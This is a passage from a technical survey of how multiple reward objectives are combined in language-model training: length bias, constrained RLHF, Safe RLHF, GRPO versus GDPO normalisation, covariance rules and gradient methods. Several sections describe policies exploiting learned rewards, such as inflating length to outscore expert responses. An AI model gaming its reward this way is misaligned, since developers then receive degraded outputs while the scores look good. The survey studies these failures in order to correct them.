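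Other methods act during policy training and don't change the reward model. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales each response's reward according to its length relative to other responses to the same prompt. On a chat benchmark, ordinary training doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaling, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

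In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show that adding length to the reward can unintentionally reverse whether training encourages or discourages a response. Many training methods compare each response with its group's average and encourage only those that score above it. Suppose three responses have quality scores of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.45, with an average of 0.49. If the third gets a bonus of 0.09 for being short, the average rises to 0.52, and training now discourages the first response even though its own score hasn't changed. In a test on stored responses, the rescaling method reversed 11.73% of these judgments when quality scores were finely graded, but only 0.30% when they were pass or fail.

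Weng and colleagues therefore compare responses on quality alone, then add a bonus only for shorter responses that are already above average. On Qwen3-4B, this cut length by 32% relative to training on quality alone and kept all of the average gain in benchmark scores, while two earlier methods kept about 75% of it at similar lengths. Because below-average responses get no bonus, being short can't make them look good. If the quality score already favors length, though, the bonus can't correct it.

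Another option is to keep updating the reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes rewards learned by distinguishing expert responses from a policy's own. With the reward frozen, the policy exploited length until its responses nearly always outscored the experts', even as their lengths moved away from those of the experts' responses. Refitting the reward during training suppressed this, and the resulting policy won 84.2% of direct comparisons with the frozen-reward policy. The refitted reward could still correlate with length, because matching expert responses doesn't require making length irrelevant.

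### When length is useful

ArmoRM's rule treats any part of a score that varies with verbosity as bias. But helpfulness scores can rise with verbosity either because annotators overrate padded answers or because thorough answers are both longer and more helpful. In the toy example, the subtraction removes 64% of the variance in helpfulness in either case, and it is impossible to determine from those scores alone how much of that variance reflected real differences in helpfulness. Experiments that vary length while holding correctness fixed, like the one with expanded mathematics solutions, can better separate the two causes.

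Removing useful length can substantially reduce accuracy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues found that both balancing the training data by length and using separate heads lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators wanted the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. When Singhal and colleagues tried balancing one dataset, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, though Bu and colleagues measured a loss of only 3.2 points with the same method and data.

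Bu and colleagues' design keeps the length head and uses a network to set its weight based on the prompt. Length can then get a positive weight for a detailed travel plan and almost none for a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy to an uncorrected one in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 28%, although the new policy's responses were shorter, at 228 tokens against 261. These results come from a single training run. ArmoRM's gate also depends on the prompt, but if all its multiples are positive, it can only change the size of the verbosity penalty, so it can't favor a longer answer when a user asks for one.

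## What happens when a policy is trained on the combined score

Training a policy on the combined score changes which responses it writes. Objectives that looked compatible on a fixed dataset can conflict on these new responses, so the combined score can keep rising while one of its components falls.

### Component rewards that stop being useful

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training pushes a component reward too far. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday dialogues. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. No people rated the replies. The researchers instead estimated real quality by averaging several other automatic measures of wording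 and diversity.

When Moskovitz and colleagues trained on one reward at a time, without a drift penalty, quality first rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at peak quality its proxy point. They then fitted a surface that predicts quality from both rewards, and its highest point didn't match the two proxy points found separately. They attribute the shift to correlation between the rewards.

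A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose two rewards $a$ and $b$ start at 0 and quality is $2a - a^2 + 2b - b^2$, which is highest when both are 1. A developer trains on $a$ alone and watches for the peak:

| Change in $b$ when $a$ rises by 1 | Quality peaks at $a$ = |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 1.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 |

The developer sets the limit for $a$ too high if the rewards rise together, and far too low if they oppose each other. But the GPT-2 experiment didn't vary the correlation between the rewards, so the peak could also have moved because the best value of one reward depends on the value of the other.

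The proposed remedy is to hold each reward at its proxy point. The most successful version, ξ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring every component reward to match its proxy point. Training raises a reward's weight when the reward is below that point and lowers it when the reward is above. The weight can become negative, which pushes the reward back down.

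This version and a looser one, which only requires each reward to reach its target, produced better replies than training with the best of ten fixed-weight settings. Targets 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results. When training ran three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO was also more stable than training with the fixed weights, which had been tuned for the shorter run.

Developers need a measure of real quality to find the proxy points, but they train reward models because human judgments are too expensive to collect for every response. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest collecting human judgments only occasionally. They also searched for the targets within a single run, which saved a lot of computation. But they had only two rewards and a small range of workable targets, so the search may have started close to a good answer. A search over ArmoRM's 19 objectives would be much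 harder.

### A weight that follows the policy's behavior

*Safe RLHF* also adjusts a weight during training, but it limits only harm. It trains a reward model $R$ on helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model $C$ on harmlessness comparisons, where a higher cost means a more harmful response. Because comparisons don't set a zero point, the loss also uses labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, which place the boundary at zero. The policy then has to solve

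$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. Writing $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_C$ for the left side of the limit, training solves

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the policy maximizes $R - \lambda C$, an ordinary weighted sum. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$, which rises while the policy's average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Suppose response A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and response B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A scores higher, 2.5 to 1.5. If the policy writes too many responses like A, the average cost exceeds the limit and $\lambda$ rises. At $\lambda = 2$, B scores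 higher, 3 to 1.

ArmoRM's gate depends only on the prompt, so its weights for a given prompt stay the same however unsafe the policy becomes. The multiplier $\lambda$ changes with the policy's behavior, but at any point in training it is the same for every prompt, like a fixed weight.

The limit also applies only to the average. The researchers first required every response to meet it, then relaxed this requirement because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, so together they meet the limit if $d = 0$. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

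Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final policy much more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also added new comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful responses.

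A narrower test compared the moving weight with seven fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low values sacrificed one quality for the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. A value between 1 and 2 might have matched it. There is also reason to expect some advantage from a moving weight because, as Moskovitz and colleagues point out, even fixing the weights at their optimal final values doesn't guarantee that training converges to the same solution.

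### What normalization does to combined rewards

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. When there are several objectives, developers usually add up the scores before normalizing. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), for example, trains a reward model with a separate output for each objective and uses the total as the reward in GRPO.

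Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, point out that the division discards information. Suppose there are two objectives, each worth 1 point if met, and two responses. The first response meets neither objective:

| Second response | Totals | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets one objective | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
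| Meets both | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO reinforces meeting both objectives no more strongly than meeting one. The total scores differ, unlike cases where score differences cancel in a weighted sum, but the normalization then removes that difference.

GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. (A further step rescales the advantages across the whole batch.) Before that step, the advantage of response $j$ is

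$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,j} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group. This is still a weighted sum, in which each objective has a weight of $1/\sigma_k$. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows that separate normalization can generally tell apart rewards that GRPO treats as equal. But within a group, responses whose differences cancel under the new weights still tie.

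In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses tie with a total of 1, because the first two meet only objective 1 and the third meets only objective 2. GDPO's normalized values are non-zero for each objective, but those for objective 1 are the exact opposite of those for objective 2, so they add up to zero. The paper nevertheless gives this as a case where GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

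The weights $1/\sigma_k$ could also amplify noise from learned reward models. If two responses have safety scores of 0.50 and 0.51, normalization turns them into −0.71 and 0.71, the same values that scores of 0 and 1 would get. Noise in a nearly constant objective can then count as much as a real difference in another. Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct or short enough, so their results don't show how it handles a reward model's decimal scores.

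In those tests, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. The table shows some of the results in percent. AIME is a mathematics competition, and a response counts as too long if it exceeds 4,000 tokens.

| Starting model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy in using software tools | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Same model, correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
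| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| Same model, responses too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| Same model, responses too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

On AIME, both methods made answers much shorter and less accurate, though GDPO lost less accuracy. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation did not solve the problem, since a policy trained that way to use software tools never learned the required format.

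Changing the weights had little effect on the trade-off. With the 7B model, halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how many responses were too long, and only a weight of one quarter made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that a policy tends to maximize the easier reward, whatever the weights. Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better. With this change, GDPO raised AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above its level before training, while 12.3% of responses were too long.

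Other teams have had less success with GDPO. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four sizes of a coding model with both methods. Average accuracy on four benchmarks differed by at most 0.2 points for the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest. The guide *What Broke & Why* reports that none of four GDPO variants beat a single combined reward in which the secondary rewards depended on correctness. It attributes this to separate normalization diluting the correctness signal. However, one of the four runs ran out of memory and another was unstable, so this is weak evidence about the method itself.

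Hu and colleagues keep the plain sum and change only what GRPO divides it by. If two rewards each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$. A response one point above the group's average total then gets these advantages:

| Correlation between the rewards | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 |

GRPO takes larger steps when the objectives conflict. Hu and colleagues want to keep this effect, but they object that the reward with the largest scale dominates it. Their method replaces the covariances in GRPO's divisor with correlations. On coding tasks, average accuracy was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than with GRPO. Every response in a group has the same divisor, so the change affects the size of the steps but not which response in the group training favors. The policy therefore improved without any change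 to the trade-off between objectives.

### Which objective falls

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for which objectives improve and which get worse. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to raise the combined score $s$, the average of objective $m$ changes by about

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s)\big]$$

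The covariance is over the policy's own responses to the same prompt. An objective improves if the responses with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on that objective. For a weighted sum with weights $g_j$, the covariance is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j g_j \operatorname{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04, conciseness has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.06. With weights of 0.5 each, accuracy's covariance with the combined score is $0.5 \times 0.04 - 0.5 \times 0.06 = -0.01$. Training will lower accuracy, even though it has a positive weight. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for conciseness, their covariances with the combined score are 0.010 and 0.033, respectively, so both improve.

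The weighted sum of the objectives' covariances with $s$ is the variance of $s$, which can't be negative. So if the weights are positive, a small step can't make every objective worse, but it can make any one of them worse. The covariances change as the policy changes, so an objective can improve early in training and decline later.

The rule describes an idealized update that changes the probabilities of responses directly. Lu and Jiang extend it, under some conditions, to the clipped updates that methods such as GRPO use. They also compare nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the starting model, eight of the nine made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and the ninth failed to learn. With Qwen3-1.7B and the same procedure, only the plain weighted sum sacrificed an objective. The same rewards can therefore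 conflict in one policy and not in another, so one can't tell from the reward model alone whether training will sacrifice an objective.

The paper's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight only when its covariance with the clipped training signal, rather than with $s$ itself, falls below a target. On the mathematics test MATH-500, final accuracy was 43.5% with COVER and 35.8% with a plain weighted sum. Accuracy still ended 10 points below its peak with COVER, compared with 15 points for the plain sum.

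### Predicting the loss from the reward model

For a reward model with linear heads, we can write this covariance in terms of the heads' weight vectors:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m^\top\, \Sigma\, w_{\text{eff}}$$

Here $w_m$ is the head for objective $m$, $w_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective direction for the prompt, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the reward model's hidden states over the policy's responses to that prompt. An objective can have a negative cosine with the effective direction and still improve, because the covariance depends on $\Sigma$ as well as on the angle between $w_m$ and $w_{\text{eff}}$.

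The labels "aligned", "orthogonal" and "in-conflict" in Nadaf's software, *reward-lens*, come from *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026). That paper examines when developers can safely optimize a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Nadaf credits the framework to Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah of Google DeepMind and claims only the implementation. The cosine cutoffs that *reward-lens* uses to assign the labels are therefore part of that implementation, and the labels are not tested predictions of what training will do.

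No one appears to have published a test of whether an internal measure of a reward model predicts which quality will degrade in a policy trained on it. Nadaf proposes one based on a "distortion index", which estimates how poorly a set of evaluations covers each quality. Researchers would leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, train a policy on that model, and check whether the quality with the highest index is the one that degrades.

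A simpler experiment could use ArmoRM. Before training, researchers would compute the cosines and covariances for its 19 objectives on the starting policy's responses. After training, they would check which measure better predicted the objectives whose scores fell. The covariances require only the scores, which any developer can log, so an internal measure like the cosines would be worth the effort only if it predicted better.

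### Conflicting gradients in the policy

An objective's gradient is the direction in the policy's parameter space that raises the objective fastest. Two objectives have conflicting gradients if the cosine between the gradients is negative, which means a small step along one gradient lowers the other objective. Each gradient has one entry per policy parameter, so the angle between two gradients is a different quantity from the angle between two heads of the reward model. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) attributes much of what a model loses when training sums the gradients to interference between them. Its method restricts updates for user preferences to directions that interfere little with basic requirements such as accuracy.

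An older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), chooses new weights at every step. Suppose the gradients are $(1,0)$ for safety and $(-3,1)$ for helpfulness. A small step along their sum, $(-2,1)$, lowers safety. MGDA uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Here the weights are about 0.76 for safety and 0.24 for helpfulness, which gives $(0.06, 0.24)$. A small step in this direction improves both objectives by the same amount.

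Equal improvement isn't always desirable, because one objective may already be close to its best value. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, therefore rescale the gradients first, so that objectives with larger gradients improve more. They call the method GAPO and tested it by training Mistral 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF:

| Policy | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Harmless responses |
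|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Trained for helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Trained for safety only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

Training for either objective alone severely worsened the other, but three methods that used both improved both average scores. Safe RLHF gained almost no safety here, unlike in its original results. Its constraint may still have worked as intended. If the starting model already met the limit on average, $\lambda$ would stay small and training would mostly improve helpfulness. A comparison that counts every extra point of harmlessness disadvantages a method that only aims to meet a limit.

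Computing a full gradient for every objective takes a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues used only the last layer's gradients. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* avoids this memory use by working with the rewards instead, but its method failed to learn in Lu and Jiang's experiments. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) applies a related gradient method directly to preference data, without a reward model, and reports better trade-offs in summarization and safety than earlier methods of that kind.

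Conflicting gradients don't fully explain why objectives get worse. Lu and Jiang found that objectives could decline even when their gradients didn't strongly conflict. They also tested four methods that work on gradients, including MGDA, and all four lowered accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Parameter changes at right angles to one another can be just as misleading. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained 20 copies of a small language model, each on a different reward, such as formality or varied vocabulary. The copies' parameters changed in directions nearly at right angles to one another. But the changes in how likely each copy was to write a given response varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. The policies had learned more similar behavior than their parameters or rewards would suggest.

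### Where a plain weighted sum holds up

A weighted sum works well when every objective has a positive covariance with the total. In Lu and Jiang's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the objectives improved together, and COVER had no clear advantage over the plain sum. It ended at most 0.02 below the sum on any objective. The SMORM policies, whose objectives mostly agreed, also improved on all five attribute scores under a single reward.

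The best policy for a weighted sum is also easy to describe. As Rafailov and colleagues showed, the best policy for a single reward multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Adding rewards therefore means multiplying probabilities. If $\pi_k$ is the best policy for reward $k$ alone, Hamidieh and colleagues write the best policy for the weighted sum as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{g_k}$$

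Suppose training for helpfulness alone multiplies the odds of response A over response B by 4, and training for safety alone divides them by 9. With weights of 0.5 each, the combined policy multiplies the odds by $\sqrt4 \times \sqrt{1/9} = 2/3$. A developer who already has the two separate policies can preview this or any other weighting without training a third. The same formula applies to a gated model such as ArmoRM, because its weights are fixed for a given prompt.

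Hamidieh and colleagues checked such previews against policies they trained directly. One set of policies used ArmoRM's heads for helpfulness and harmlessness. When the new reward was a combination of the old ones, the previews recovered most of the gain from training, often with errors no larger than the difference between two training runs. The formula is exact only if each separate policy is the best one for its reward, and applying it one token at a time adds another approximation.

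A plain sum also needs less data and computation than the alternatives. It doesn't require a measure of real quality to set targets, safety labels to set a limit, or a separate gradient for each objective. Developers who use one can log the component scores during training, compute each objective's covariance with the total, and change the weights if the covariance turns negative for an objective they want to protect.
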